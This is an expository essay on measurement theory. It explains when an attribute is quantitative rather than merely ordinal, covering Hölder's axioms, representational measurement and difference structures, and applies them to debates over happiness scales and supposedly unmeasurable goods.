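# When an attribute is quantitative: measurement theory and the idea of goods that cannot be measured

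## Attributes, orderings and numbers

Measurement theory is the study of what must be true of the world for numbers to express amounts of something. It goes back to the late nineteenth century, when scientists such as Hermann von Helmholtz and Otto Hölder asked what justifies expressing lengths and weights as numbers. Psychologists and economists faced the same question when they began to assign numbers to abilities, attitudes and feelings. Philosophers face it too, because people often claim that goods such as friendship, autonomy or health cannot be measured, and that claim can mean several things.

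Survey answers raise the central problem of whether equal differences between numbers reflect equal differences in the attribute. Suppose a woman rates her happiness at 4 out of 10 in January and at 6 in June. She is probably happier in June, but there may not be anything in her state of mind that corresponds to "2 more". If a friend went from 7 to 9 over the same months, the ratings alone would not show that both women gained the same amount of happiness. *Measurement in Science*, the entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this point about opinion surveys. When people mark their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no reason in advance to think that the step from 5 to 6 reflects the same increase in strength of opinion as the step from 6 to 7.

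### Objects, attributes and procedures

Arguments about happiness scores often confuse the objects, the attribute and the procedure. The objects are the things that differ, such as rods, minerals or people. An attribute is a respect in which they differ, such as length, hardness or happiness. A procedure is a way of assigning a number to an object, such as laying a tape along a rod or putting a question to a person. The mark on the tape and the tick on the questionnaire are, strictly, facts about the instrument. Inferring something about the rod or the person from them requires assumptions about how the instrument works.

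A measurement procedure can be poor even when the attribute is quantitative. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, gives the example of a batch of badly made thermometers. If their errors are random, the average of many readings converges on the right answer. If they all err in the same direction, even infinitely many readings will not help. Temperature is quantitative in both cases. Plant is interested in happiness surveys, and he compares people's use of a 0–10 scale to measuring sticks that may be crooked or of unequal lengths. An object measured with a crooked stick still has a length.

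Conversely, a precise procedure can return numbers for something that has only an order. To find the Rockwell C hardness of a piece of steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into it under a standard load and converts the depth of the dent into a number. JCGM's *[VIM3] 1.26 ordinal quantity*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, lists Rockwell C hardness among the properties that have an order but no algebraic operations, and adds that their differences and ratios have no physical meaning. Equal steps on the dial match equal steps of depth, because depth is a length, but it does not follow that they match equal steps of hardness, or that hardness has steps with sizes at all.

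Critics of a happiness score may therefore be making either of two complaints, which Larroulet Philippi (2024) distinguishes in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*. The first is that the survey question gives no ground for reading equal steps in the answers as equal steps in happiness; perhaps the answers rise with the logarithm of happiness. The second is that happiness itself has no steps of definite size. These complaints do not support each other. A critic who suspects a logarithmic relation has already granted that happiness is a quantity, since only quantities can be related in that way.

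### Length, hardness and temperature

A level of an attribute is a *degree*, whether or not the attribute is quantitative. An attribute is quantitative when its degrees, besides having an order, are sums of one another, so that the differences and ratios between them have definite sizes. The degrees of a quantitative attribute are *magnitudes*. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, reserves "magnitude" for these degrees, and Larroulet Philippi follows him. Metrologists, who study measurement in the natural sciences and engineering, call Rockwell hardness an "ordinal quantity", whereas Michell would deny that an attribute with only an order is a quantity. The draft fourth edition of the metrologists' vocabulary, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps "ordinal quantity" but drops "magnitude", partly because that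 word is hard to translate.

Length is the easiest case. Anyone can see which of two rods is longer by putting them side by side, and can add their lengths by laying them end to end.

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness ranks ten minerals by which scratches which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Diamond scratches corundum, at 9, and corundum scratches topaz, at 8, but the scratches do not show whether the two differences in hardness are equal. The numbers only label places in the ranking, so any other ten increasing numbers would record the scratches equally well.

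Temperature is a quantity, like length, but it resembles hardness in that combining bodies does not add their temperatures. Pouring a bucket of water at 30 °C into another at 30 °C produces a larger amount of water at 30 °C, whereas laying rods end to end adds their lengths. Medieval followers of Aristotle denied that heat was a quantity because two hot bodies in contact do not make a greater heat, as two bodies make a greater length. But a quantity requires additive relations between its degrees, not between the objects that have them, and ten one-degree rises do make a ten-degree rise. Physicists needed centuries of theory and experiment to show that temperature has this structure, and the evidence for it is still entirely indirect.

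### Complete and partial orders

All three attributes have at least an order, which has an exact definition. Write *a* > *b* for "degree *a* is greater than degree *b*". The degrees of an attribute form a complete order when the relation > has three properties:

- *Transitivity*: if *a* > *b* and *b* > *c*, then *a* > *c*.
- *Asymmetry*: if *a* > *b*, then it is not the case that *b* > *a*.
- *Connectedness*: if *a* and *b* are different degrees, then either *a* > *b* or *b* > *a*.

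Two objects are tied when they have the same degree of an attribute, as two rods of equal length do. So in a complete order, any two objects are either tied or one has a greater degree than the other.

The definition sets no condition on the distances between degrees. Lengths and places on the Mohs scale both satisfy all three conditions, so evidence that people can rank things consistently, however much of it there is, does not show that the ranking reflects underlying amounts. An attribute whose degrees form a complete order but have no additive structure is *merely ordinal*.

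A partial order is transitive and asymmetric but not connected, so some pairs of different degrees are unranked. Larroulet Philippi finds a case in Michell's example of the "functional independence" of elderly people, which a standard form assesses by listing everyday activities such as bathing, dressing and climbing stairs. On one definition, a person is more independent than another if she can do everything the other can and at least one thing more. This order would be complete if everyone lost these abilities in the same sequence, but people do not. If Ann can dress and bathe but cannot climb stairs, while Bert can dress and climb stairs but cannot bathe, neither is more independent than the other by this definition.

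Neither Ann nor Bert is more independent than the other, but they are not equal either. If they were equal, any improvement in Ann would put her ahead. Suppose she regains the ability to groom herself, which Bert lacks. She is now more independent than she was, but Bert can still climb stairs and she cannot, so the two remain unranked. An assessor who counts activities will give them 2 each at the start and then put Ann ahead by 3 to 2, but the counting produces both the tie and the lead.

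It is open to dispute whether functional independence is just a set of abilities, and Larroulet Philippi thinks researchers may reasonably conceive of it otherwise. Either way, if neither of two things is greater than the other, they may be equal or they may be incomparable.

### Where the sizes of differences enter

For many purposes an order is enough. If one of two drugs would leave every patient in less pain than the other, someone choosing between them does not need to know how much less. The sizes of the differences are needed once a gain in one place has to make up for a loss in another.

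Averages are the most common case. Suppose two people in one village both report a happiness of 5, while in a second village one reports 3 and the other 8. The averages are 5 and 5.5. Replacing the label 8 with 6 leaves everyone's place in the ranking unchanged but lowers the second village's average to 4.5, below the first village's. If happiness is quantitative, there is a fact about which set of labels better fits the distances between levels of happiness, though it may be hard to discover. If happiness is merely ordinal, there is no such fact, and the question of which village is happier on average has no answer. Plant notes that the 2023 *World Happiness Report*, which put Finland first with an average of 7.8, could not have ranked countries by averages if the answers were only rankings.

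The same is true of expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. Suppose we replace the second village with an operation that is equally likely to leave a patient at 3 or at 8, and the first with a treatment that is certain to leave him at 5. Whether the operation has the higher expected value depends on which labels are right.

Finally, a trade-off compares differences at two places on the scale. Suppose losing a job takes people from 7 to 5, and a certain pay rise takes poorer people from 3 to 4. If we take the numbers at face value, the job loss matters as much as two such pay rises. If steps near the bottom of the scale are really twice as large as steps near the top, it matters only as much as one.

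*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) examines how serious this danger is in practice in the economics of wellbeing. It reproduces 73 papers from leading journals, with 1,610 regressions between them, and calculates how far the response scale would have to be stretched or compressed to reverse each result. To test whether a result can be reversed at all, it cuts the scale at every point and compares the groups' shares of answers at or below the cut. A relabelling that preserves the order can reverse the sign of the difference only if one group does better at some cuts and worse at others, and in that case some relabelling always will. The difference between the two villages can be reversed, because the second village has a larger share of answers at or below 3 but a smaller share at or below 5.

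Kaiser and Lepinteur also ran an experiment on how respondents use the scale, and found that they depart only mildly from equal steps. About 20% of the published results could change sign under departures of that size, and about 60% could if any order-preserving relabelling is allowed. The trade-offs were more sensitive to relabelling. Even under mild departures, the rate at which income compensates for unemployment, the kind of figure governments use to put a money value on policies, could vary by a factor of ten.

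These figures partly support Plant, who had reviewed the earlier evidence and expected plausible distortions to overturn few conclusions. At worst, he thought, women might turn out happier than men and some countries might change rank. He seems right about most comparisons of more and less, but too optimistic about relative sizes. The 20% figure, however, is a finding about the procedure, because Kaiser and Lepinteur assume an underlying state with definite distances and examine how faithfully the answers track them. For somebody who doubts that happiness has distances, the relevant figure is the 60% of results that would not survive on order alone, or equivalently the 40% that would.

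### Hard to measure and unmeasurable in principle

The philosopher Daniel Wodak uses the crowds at two presidential inaugurations to explain what a rank order is. It was easy to know that more people attended Barack Obama's in 2009 than Donald Trump's in 2017, but hard to know how many more. The example works for crowds, because a crowd contains a definite number of people and so the difference between the two had a definite size. Larroulet Philippi objects that when the attribute itself is ordinal, the difference has no size, so it is a category mistake to speak of not knowing how large it is.

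A good may be *hard to measure*, as the crowds were, because observers lack access to a structure that exists. People may misremember or conceal what they feel, or nobody may have built the instrument yet. Or a good may be *unmeasurable in principle*, because the structure that a measure would represent is missing. If the degrees of friendship form a complete order without additive structure, then one friendship can be closer than another, but there is no answer to how much closer it is. If they form only a partial order, then for some pairs of friendships there is no answer even to which is closer. Better questionnaires and larger samples would help when a good is hard to measure, but if the structure is missing, they could only reveal its absence.

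People who agree that survey answers give only a ranking can still disagree about why. Plant observes that some think feelings are not quantities, while others hold the incompatible view that feelings are quantities but nobody knows how the scales map onto them. He rejects the first view on the grounds that for happiness to be a quantity is just for individuals to be able to be more or less happy, which hardly anybody doubts. But "more" establishes only an order, and a quantity also needs additive structure. Minerals can be more or less hard, for example, but the scratch test that mineralogists use to show this is no evidence that hardness comes in amounts. There may be good reasons to think happiness has additive structure, but the fact that people can be more or less happy is not enough to show it.

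Michell holds that such reasons must be scientific. On his account, the claim that an attribute is quantitative is a hypothesis about the world, which could be false, and testing it comes logically before devising instruments. A researcher who builds the instrument first may get numbers from it whether or not the attribute is quantitative.

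## The additive structure that makes an attribute quantitative

To test the hypothesis that an attribute is quantitative, we first need to know exactly what it means. The mathematician Otto Hölder gave the best-known answer in 1901. Michell and Ernst (1996) translated the first part of his paper into English in *The Axioms of Quantity and the Theory of Measurement*. According to their introduction, Hölder wanted to know what structure an attribute must have for the ratios between its magnitudes to be positive real numbers, not how people measure things in practice.

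### Hölder's conditions

The conditions concern magnitudes, such as particular lengths, and a relation of addition between them. The equation *a* + *b* = *c* means that the magnitude *c* consists entirely of two separate parts, *a* and *b*. The letters stand for lengths rather than numbers. The plus sign describes a relation between those lengths, not the act of laying rods end to end, so one metre and two metres make up three metres even if no one ever does this. One magnitude is greater than another when it consists of the other plus something more, so *a* > *b* means that *a* = *b* + *d* for some magnitude *d*.

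Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, gives seven conditions for an "unbounded continuous quantity", which differ slightly from Hölder's own seven. For any magnitudes *a*, *b* and *c*:

1. Exactly one of these is true: *a* = *b*, or *a* = *b* + *d* for some *d*, or *b* = *a* + *d* for some *d*. Two lengths are either the same, or one exceeds the other by a definite length.
2. *a* + *b* > *a*. Adding a length always makes a greater length.
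3. *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. The order of adding two lengths makes no difference.
4. *a* + (*b* + *c*) = (*a* + *b*) + *c*. With three lengths, it makes no difference which two go together first.
5. There is always a magnitude equal to *a* + *b*. Any two lengths have a sum, so there is no greatest length.
6. There is always a magnitude less than *a*. There is no shortest length.
7. Every non-empty class of magnitudes that has an upper bound has a least upper bound. If some length is at least as great as every length in a class, then there is a shortest length of which that is true.

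The first five conditions specify the additive structure. Condition 1 is a strong requirement for an attribute like happiness. If a woman is happier in June than in January, the difference must itself be an amount of happiness, which could be greater or less than other amounts.

The last two conditions make length continuous. Because there is no shortest length, there is always a length between any two others. If *a* exceeds *b* by *d*, then adding something less than *d* to *b* gives a length between them. Condition 7 rules out any remaining gaps. For example, the lengths that could be the side of a square with an area of less than two square metres have an upper bound of two metres, and their least upper bound is the square root of 2, about 1.414 metres. If the only lengths were rational multiples of a metre, there would be no least upper bound, and the series of lengths would have a gap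 there.

An attribute can be continuous without being quantitative. Condition 7 concerns only which magnitudes are greater than which, so continuity is, as Michell points out, purely ordinal. Pain could vary smoothly, with no jumps from one level to the next, and still not come in amounts, because degrees of pain might have no sums. The size of a crowd is a quantity because it is additive, but it isn't continuous, since it goes up in steps of one person.

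The conditions also differ in how directly they can be tested. Michell notes that conditions 3 and 4 can be tested directly on rods of a convenient size. If one rod exactly spans two others laid end to end, it should still span them after those two swap places. Nobody can test continuity on its own, because no finite set of observations could show that a series has no holes.

### The Archimedean property

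The conditions together imply that no magnitude is infinitely larger than another. This is the *Archimedean property*: for any magnitudes *a* and *b*, some multiple of *a* is greater than *b*. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, explain it with rods. Enough copies of even a very short rod, laid end to end, will be longer than any other rod.

Hölder proved this from continuity, and a short version of the proof is as follows. Suppose the property fails, so that none of the multiples *a*, 2*a*, 3*a* and so on is greater than *b*. Then *b* is an upper bound for the multiples, so by condition 7 they have a least upper bound, *s*. Since *s* is greater than *a*, condition 1 gives a magnitude *t* such that *s* = *t* + *a*. Since *t* is less than *s*, it is not an upper bound, so some multiple *na* is greater than *t*. Adding *a* to both makes (*n* + 1)*a* greater than *s*. But no multiple of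 *a* can be greater than *s*, so the property holds.

This result also let Hölder prove condition 3 instead of assuming it. For any length *c*, however small, the lengths *a* and *b* each lie between two neighbouring multiples of *c*, so *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* both lie within the same stretch of length 2*c*. Since *c* can be as small as we like, the two sums must be equal.

Later theorists mostly assume the Archimedean property outright and leave out continuity. The introduction to Michell and Ernst's translation defends Hölder's choice to assume continuity, on the grounds that it is part of the scientific concept of quantity.

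The Archimedean property can fail for a value. Suppose somebody believes that each further mild headache adds the same amount of badness, but that no number of mild headaches is as bad as a year of torture. On that view, badness can be ordered and, to some extent, added, but no number expresses how many times worse the torture is than a headache.

### Ratios as real numbers

*Measurement in Science* explains that in Euclid's *Elements*, one magnitude measures another when the second is a whole multiple of the first. Two magnitudes have a common measure if some magnitude measures both. But the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure, so Greek mathematicians needed a way to compare ratios that did not rely on one.

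Euclid's solution was to compare multiples. The ratio of *a* to *b* is greater than the ratio of *c* to *d* if there are whole numbers *n* and *m* such that *na* is greater than *mb* but *nc* is not greater than *md*.

The ratios 4:3 and 6:5 can be compared using rods of 3, 4, 5 and 6 cm. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 5, *n* copies of the 4 cm rod reach 16 cm, further than the 15 cm reached by *m* copies of the 3 cm rod, so 4:3 is greater than 5/4. But *n* copies of the 6 cm rod reach 24 cm, less than the 25 cm reached by *m* copies of the 5 cm rod, so 6:5 is less than 5/4. The ratio 4:3 is therefore greater than 6:5. Somebody without a ruler could reach the same conclusion by laying out the copies and seeing which row is longer in each case.

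Hölder used the same comparison to get from ratios to numbers. For the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, we check for every fraction *m*/*n* whether *n* diagonals are longer than *m* sides. Five diagonals are longer than seven sides, so 7/5 lies below the ratio. Twelve diagonals are slightly shorter than seventeen sides, so 17/12 lies above it. Every fraction goes into either a lower class or an upper class, and every fraction in the lower class is less than every fraction in the upper one. The Archimedean property guarantees that neither class is empty. The mathematician Richard Dedekind had already defined a real number as such a division, which he called a cut. So each ratio of magnitudes determines exactly one positive real number, which here is the square root of 2.

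Hölder called this number the *measure-number* of one magnitude in units of the other. He proved that if the unit stays the same, the measure-number of *a* + *c* is the measure-number of *a* plus that of *c*. He also proved that changing the unit only multiplies all measure-numbers by a constant, as when two yards become six feet. Later theorists developed this work into representation and uniqueness theorems, many of which start from observable relations between objects.

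Michell therefore defines measurement as discovering or estimating the ratio of a magnitude to a unit of the same attribute. On this definition, any quantitative attribute is measurable in principle, because the ratios exist even if nobody has found a way to estimate them. If autonomy had the structure Hölder describes, it might be very hard to measure, but it would still be measurable in principle.

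### What order leaves open

The same four rods show how much of this structure an order alone provides. The ratio 6/3 must be greater than 4/5 because its numerator is larger and its denominator is smaller. Any other four numbers in the same order would give the same result.

The comparison of 6/5 with 4/3 is different, because the ratio with the larger numerator also has the larger denominator. Initially, 6/5 is the smaller ratio, at 1.2 against about 1.33. Relabelling 4 as 3.5 preserves the order, since 3 < 3.5 < 5 < 6, but 3.5/3 is only about 1.17, so 6/5 is now the greater ratio. The relabelling also changes how differences compare, since the step from 3 to 4 was as large as the step from 5 to 6 and is now half as large.

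For rods, the new label is wrong. Four copies of the second rod laid end to end are longer than five copies of the first, which could not happen if their lengths were 3.5 and 3. But if 3, 4, 5 and 6 only give an order, as numbers on the Mohs scale do, there are no sums to contradict the new label.

Michell draws from such cases the slogan that order is half of quantity. He observes that the full set of comparisons between ratios captures what it is to be a continuous quantity, and he sorts these comparisons into two classes. In the first, the ratio with the larger numerator has the smaller denominator (or the denominators are equal), and order decides which ratio is larger. In the second, the ratio with the larger numerator also has the larger denominator, and he holds that the result depends on addition. He argues that the classes are equally large, so additive structure must be the other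 half. They should match in size because swapping denominators turns a comparison of the first kind into one of the second, as when 6/3 and 4/5 become 6/5 and 4/3.

The proportion is not exact, however. When 6/5 is compared with 3/4, the larger numerator goes with the larger denominator, so Michell would put this comparison in the additive half. But order alone decides it, because 6 is greater than 5 and 3 is less than 4, which puts the first ratio above 1 and the second below it. There are twelve ways to compare two ratios using each of the four magnitudes once. Michell's rule puts six in each class, but order decides eight and leaves four open. His slogan therefore overstates the share that depends on addition, but his main point requires only that some comparisons do. Evidence that an attribute is quantitative has to come from comparisons that order leaves open, and the tests known as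 cancellation conditions use those comparisons.

This refutes the inference from "more" to "how much more". Two sets of numbers can have the same order but differ in which of two ratios is greater, so the order of the degrees does not fix how much greater one is than another. Plant's argument about happiness relied on the inference from order to amount, and *The psychometricians' fallacy* (2009) is named after it.

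Still, the inference is a natural one. Larroulet Philippi quotes the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, who in 1899 found the idea that "more" might not involve quantity "so startling that I must excuse myself from further discussion of it". Rashdall had a point, because if one experience is more pleasant than another, it is hard to say what the extra pleasantness could be except an additional amount of pleasantness. Some orders do not involve amounts, such as military rank, where a colonel is above a captain but not by any quantity of rank. However, regulations create military ranks, whereas pleasure is something people feel, and every natural attribute that allows "more" may come in amounts. According to Larroulet Philippi, Michell is the only recent writer to have tried to explain how an attribute could allow "more" without coming in amounts. The relabelling argument does not settle whether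 any natural attribute is like that, but it shows that if Rashdall was right about pleasure, the reason lies in what pleasure is like and not in the word "more".

### Adding magnitudes and adding objects

An attribute is *extensive* when the magnitude of a whole object is the sum of the magnitudes of its parts. Mass is extensive, so a planet has as much mass as all its parts together, even though nobody can put those parts on a balance. People often confuse extensiveness, which is a fact about objects, with the addition of magnitudes.

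Density is additive but not extensive. A litre of aluminium weighs about 2.7 kg, a litre of titanium about 4.5 kg and a litre of cast iron about 7.2 kg. The litre of iron therefore balances the litres of aluminium and titanium together, which shows that the density of iron is the sum of the other two densities. But gluing the aluminium to the titanium produces a two-litre block with an average density of 3.6 kg per litre, not 7.2.

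Temperature is not extensive either, as the example of the buckets of water showed. Narens and Luce note that when two gases mix in fixed proportions, the temperature of the mixture is a weighted average of the two temperatures. Nobody now doubts that density and temperature are quantities, so a quantity need not be extensive. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, counts the acceptance of non-extensive quantities as one of the main advances in understanding measurement, after the extension of ratios to magnitudes with no common measure.

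Some philosophers add to the confusion by using "additive" to mean extensive. The confusion also appears in the work of Johannes von Kries, a German physiologist who attacked the measurement of sensations in 1882. He wrote that a loud tone does not contain a certain number of faint tones in the way that a foot contains twelve inches. Larroulet Philippi points out that this compares a tone, which is an object that has a loudness, with a foot, which is itself a magnitude of length. The foot should instead be compared with a degree of loudness, and whether that degree is the sum of smaller ones is a separate question from whether one tone contains others.

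People make similar remarks about human goods. Two people with mild toothache do not add up to one person with severe toothache, and two acquaintances do not add up to one close friend. Both remarks are true, but they show only that pain and closeness are not extensive. Somebody who denies that pain is a quantity would have to argue that no degree of pain is ever the sum of two others, and somebody who wants to show that it is one would have to find evidence of such sums, as weighing equal volumes provides for density.

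## How numbers come to represent an attribute

Hölder's conditions concern magnitudes, but people observe objects. We can see one rod extend past another and can lay the two end to end, but we never observe their lengths apart from the rods. In the *representational theory of measurement*, theorists start from objects and the observable relations between them, and ask when numbers can represent those relations.

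In the 1920s, the physicist Norman Campbell distinguished two kinds of measurement. *Fundamental* measurement rests on concatenation, a physical way of combining objects that corresponds to addition. *Derived* measurement calculates one number from others, as density is calculated from mass and volume. Campbell thought that all measurement had to start from concatenation, which left psychologists with little to measure, since nobody knew how to combine two feelings in this way. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) set out a more general approach, in which concatenation is only one of the relations that numbers can represent. Suppes developed this approach further with the psychologists David Krantz, Duncan Luce and Amos Tversky in a three-volume treatise that began to appear in 1971.

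### Structures and mappings

An *empirical structure* is a set of objects with one or more relations that observers can check. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of everybody now alive, with the relation "was born before". A *numerical structure* is a set of numbers with relations or operations, such as "greater than" or addition. On this theory, measuring means assigning a number to each object so that a relation holds between objects exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their numbers. Mathematicians call such a mapping a *homomorphism*. It may give two objects the same number, as it should for two rods of equal length.

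A *representation theorem* shows that a homomorphism exists whenever the empirical relations satisfy certain axioms. The simplest one concerns order. If we can rank a finite set of minerals by scratching them, we can assign 1 to the softest, 2 to the next softest and so on, giving tied minerals the same number. Harder minerals then always have higher numbers. The proof requires only that the ranking is transitive and covers every pair. A *uniqueness theorem* shows which other assignments of numbers would represent the same relations. Here, as with the Mohs scale, any other increasing series would work equally well. A change of numbers that preserves the relations they represent is an *admissible transformation*.

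A representation theorem is informative only when it uses simple and familiar relations between numbers, such as > and +. Suppes and Zinnes point out that if we allow sufficiently contrived relations, any finite empirical structure matches some numerical structure.

### Measuring rods by counting copies

For rods, write *a* ∘ *b* for the rod we get by laying *a* and *b* end to end. Write *a* ≿ *b* for "*a* is at least as long as *b*", *a* ≻ *b* for "*a* is longer than *b*" and *a* ∼ *b* for "they are equally long". Assume that we can combine any two rods and make as many copies of them as we like. Bennett and Miller (2023), in *The Conventionality of Real-Valued Quantities*, list seven axioms, which must hold for all rods *a*, *b* and *c*:

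- *Connectedness*: either *a* ≿ *b* or *b* ≿ *a*.
- *Transitivity*: if *a* ≿ *b* and *b* ≿ *c*, then *a* ≿ *c*.
- *Associativity*: *a* ∘ (*b* ∘ *c*) ∼ (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c*.
- *Monotonicity*: *a* ≿ *b* exactly when *a* ∘ *c* ≿ *b* ∘ *c*, and likewise if *c* comes first. Adding the same rod to both sides never changes which is longer.
- *Positivity*: *a* ∘ *b* ≻ *a*.
- *Solvability*: if *a* ≻ *b*, there is a rod *c* such that *a* ∼ *b* ∘ *c*.
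- *Archimedean axiom*: some number of copies of *a*, laid end to end, is at least as long as *b*.

These conditions resemble Hölder's, but they are about rods and what happens when we compare them. Narens and Luce distinguish the axioms that must hold if an additive mapping exists from solvability, which need not hold but is assumed to make the proof work. Suppose a workshop has only rods of 2 cm and 3 cm and whatever it can build from them. Their lengths in centimetres still represent them, even though no rod fills the 1 cm gap between the shortest two.

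To measure the rods, we choose one of them, *e*, as the unit. Rows of one, two, three and more copies of *e* form a *standard sequence*, like the centimetre marks on a ruler. By the Archimedean axiom, the rows eventually reach the end of any rod *a*. If *a* is longer than seven copies of *e* but shorter than eight, its number lies between 7 and 8. For a closer estimate, we can use a smaller unit or, equivalently, more copies of *a*. If ten copies of *a* reach past 73 copies of *e* but not past 74, the number lies between 7.3 and 7.4. In general, if *n* copies of *a* are at least as long as *m* copies of *e* but shorter than *m* + 1 copies, the number lies between *m*/*n* and (*m* + 1)/*n*. These limits are 1/*n* apart, so as *n* grows they close in on a single number, φ(*a*).

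The numbers we get this way add up correctly. Suppose *n* copies of another rod, *b*, are at least as long as *k* copies of *e* but shorter than *k* + 1 copies. Then *n* copies of *a* ∘ *b* are at least as long as *m* + *k* copies of *e* but shorter than *m* + *k* + 2 copies. So φ(*a* ∘ *b*) can differ from φ(*a*) + φ(*b*) by at most 2/*n*, and since *n* can be as large as we like, the two are equal.

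The numbers also preserve the order. If *a* is longer than *b*, then by solvability some rod *c* makes up the difference, so φ(*a*) = φ(*b*) + φ(*c*). Enough copies of *c* would reach the end of *e*, so φ(*c*) is greater than zero, and φ(*a*) is greater than φ(*b*).

To prove uniqueness, suppose a second assignment ψ also preserves order and addition but gives *e* the number *r* instead of 1. Both assignments must preserve the comparison between the *n* copies of *a* and the rows of *e*. So φ(*a*) lies between *m*/*n* and (*m* + 1)/*n*, while ψ(*a*) lies between *rm*/*n* and *r*(*m* + 1)/*n*. Dividing by *r* puts ψ(*a*)/*r* between the same limits as φ(*a*). These limits converge to a single number as *n* increases, so ψ(*a*) = *r*φ(*a*). Conversely, multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant preserves order and addition.

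We are therefore free to choose only the unit. Suppes and Zinnes illustrate this with Stendhal's weight. "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear meaning until we know the unit, but if he weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen, that ratio is the same in pounds and kilograms.

### Comparing gaps

In a *difference structure*, observers only compare gaps between pairs of objects, so nothing is concatenated. For instance, a listener might judge whether two notes are further apart in pitch than two others. In an example closer to economics, Suppes and Zinnes imagine a man who owns *a* and *c* and decides that he will not pay more to replace *a* with *b* than to replace *c* with *d*.

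The axioms require more than a consistent ranking of gaps. For four notes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, ordered from highest to lowest, if the gap from *a* to *b* is no larger than the gap from *c* to *d*, then the gap from *a* to *c* must be no larger than the gap from *b* to *d*. Both of the wider gaps include the stretch from *b* to *c*, and adding the same stretch to each side should not change which is larger. A listener who judged otherwise would not be responding to gaps that can be added together. Other axioms require that every gap has a midpoint and that no gap is infinitely larger than another.

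When the axioms hold, we can assign 0 to one note and 1 to a higher one. The note midway between them must then be 0.5, and the note as far above the second as the second is above the first must be 2. Repeatedly halving and copying these intervals fixes the numbers for all the other notes. The numbers are therefore unique once we have chosen a zero and a unit. Suppes and Zinnes give a short proof that both choices are free. If we replace every number *x* with α*x* + β, where α is positive, each difference *x* − *y* becomes α(*x* − *y*), so larger differences stay larger.

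Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. The step from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C, and it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit, at 36 degrees against 18. But 30 °C is numerically twice 15 °C only because of where Celsius puts zero. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 86 and 59 degrees.

Narens and Luce remark that differences behave like line segments joined at their ends, so measuring them takes the same mathematics as measuring rods. This matters for happiness, which has no obvious zero and which nobody can concatenate. If people could compare gains in happiness in a way that satisfied these axioms, "2 more" would have a definite meaning once we had fixed a unit.

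Researchers would have to check that the comparisons satisfy these conditions. Psychologists have long asked people to find the tone halfway between two others. If *b* is halfway between *a* and *c*, *c* is halfway between *b* and *d*, and *d* is halfway between *c* and *e*, then *c* should also be halfway between *a* and *e*. Suppes and Zinnes complained that experimenters too seldom tested this. A related check failed in a 1970s experiment that Rizza (2025) reports in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*. Listeners heard two sounds and produced a third of average loudness, which was consistently louder when the two sounds came in one order than in the other. This kind of averaging therefore does not work like taking the mean of two numbers.

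### What we find and what we choose

The axioms for rods do not specify how to combine the rods. The philosopher Brian Ellis pointed out in the 1960s that we could join two rods at right angles and count the rod that spans the gap between their free ends as their combination. Rods of 3 cm and 4 cm then make a rod of 5 cm.

This operation satisfies all seven axioms. The grouping of three rods makes no difference, every combination is longer than its parts, and enough copies of a short rod exceed a long one, although doubling the length takes four copies instead of two. So this operation also has an additive measure, the square of the usual length, because 9 + 16 = 25. The two measures rank all rods in the same order but give different ratios. The 4 cm rod is 4/3 of the 3 cm rod on the usual measure and 16/9 of it on the other. This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem, which applies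 only to sets of numbers that represent the same operation.

We could also keep laying rods end to end but multiply their numbers instead of adding them. If a 1 cm rod gets the number 10 and a 2 cm rod gets 100, the 3 cm rod they make gets 1,000, which is 10 × 100. This choice is harmless because it records the same facts about the same operation in a different notation. Ellis's example is more troubling because it changes the operation, which also changes the answer to how many times longer one rod is than another.

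We do not simply choose additive structure, because whether an operation satisfies the axioms is not up to us. Pouring two equally warm buckets of water together violates positivity, because the mixture is no warmer than either bucket, so it cannot count as adding temperatures.

The theorem does not settle which of two operations that satisfy its axioms adds *lengths*. One answer is that the operations belong to different attributes. The numbers obtained by joining rods at right angles give the area of a square built on each rod, and areas are as real as lengths. This seems right, but it means that the order of the rods does not identify the attribute being measured, since length and the area of that square rank rods identically. Suppose psychologists found two ways of combining pleasures that both satisfied the axioms, and one scale was the square of the other. "Twice as pleasant" would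 then be ambiguous until they said which attribute they meant.

It also matters that we can specify the operation without using the numbers. Suppose degrees of pain formed a continuous series but had no other structure. We could label them in order with the positive real numbers and define the "sum" of two degrees as the degree whose label is the sum of their labels. This operation would satisfy every axiom, but only because we had copied the addition from the labels, and different labels would give different sums. Laying rods end to end is evidence of additive structure because people can do it and observe the result before assigning any numbers.

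Bennett and Miller find that we also have a choice about which kind of numbers to use. Rods that satisfy the axioms always map into the positive real numbers. If every two rods have a common measure, they also map into the rational numbers, and either system works equally well because a homomorphism may leave some numbers unused. However, some philosophers who believe that quantities are real features of the world want every number in the system to correspond to a magnitude. This requires some lengths to have no common measure if we use the real numbers, and all of them to have one if we use the rationals.

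Bennett and Miller rightly reject the idea that a choice of notation can settle a factual question about length. They think only empirical investigation of the attribute can answer such a question. The same applies to whether lengths are continuous, as Hölder's conditions require. Physicists can represent lengths by real numbers, but this is not enough to show that the series of lengths has no gaps.

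### Errors, finite data and measuring procedures

The axioms describe comparisons without error. Suppose each of a hundred rods is a tenth of a millimetre longer than the one before. To the naked eye, each rod looks the same length as its neighbour, but the last looks longer than the first. No numbers can represent these judgements, because neighbouring rods would need the same number, so all hundred rods would share it, but the first and last would need different numbers.

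The axioms also require an infinite supply of rods, because every combination is longer than its parts and we can always combine again. Narens and Luce note that, in reality, pan balances collapse and rods need a flat surface to lie on. Theorists have since extended the theory to operations that work only up to a limit.

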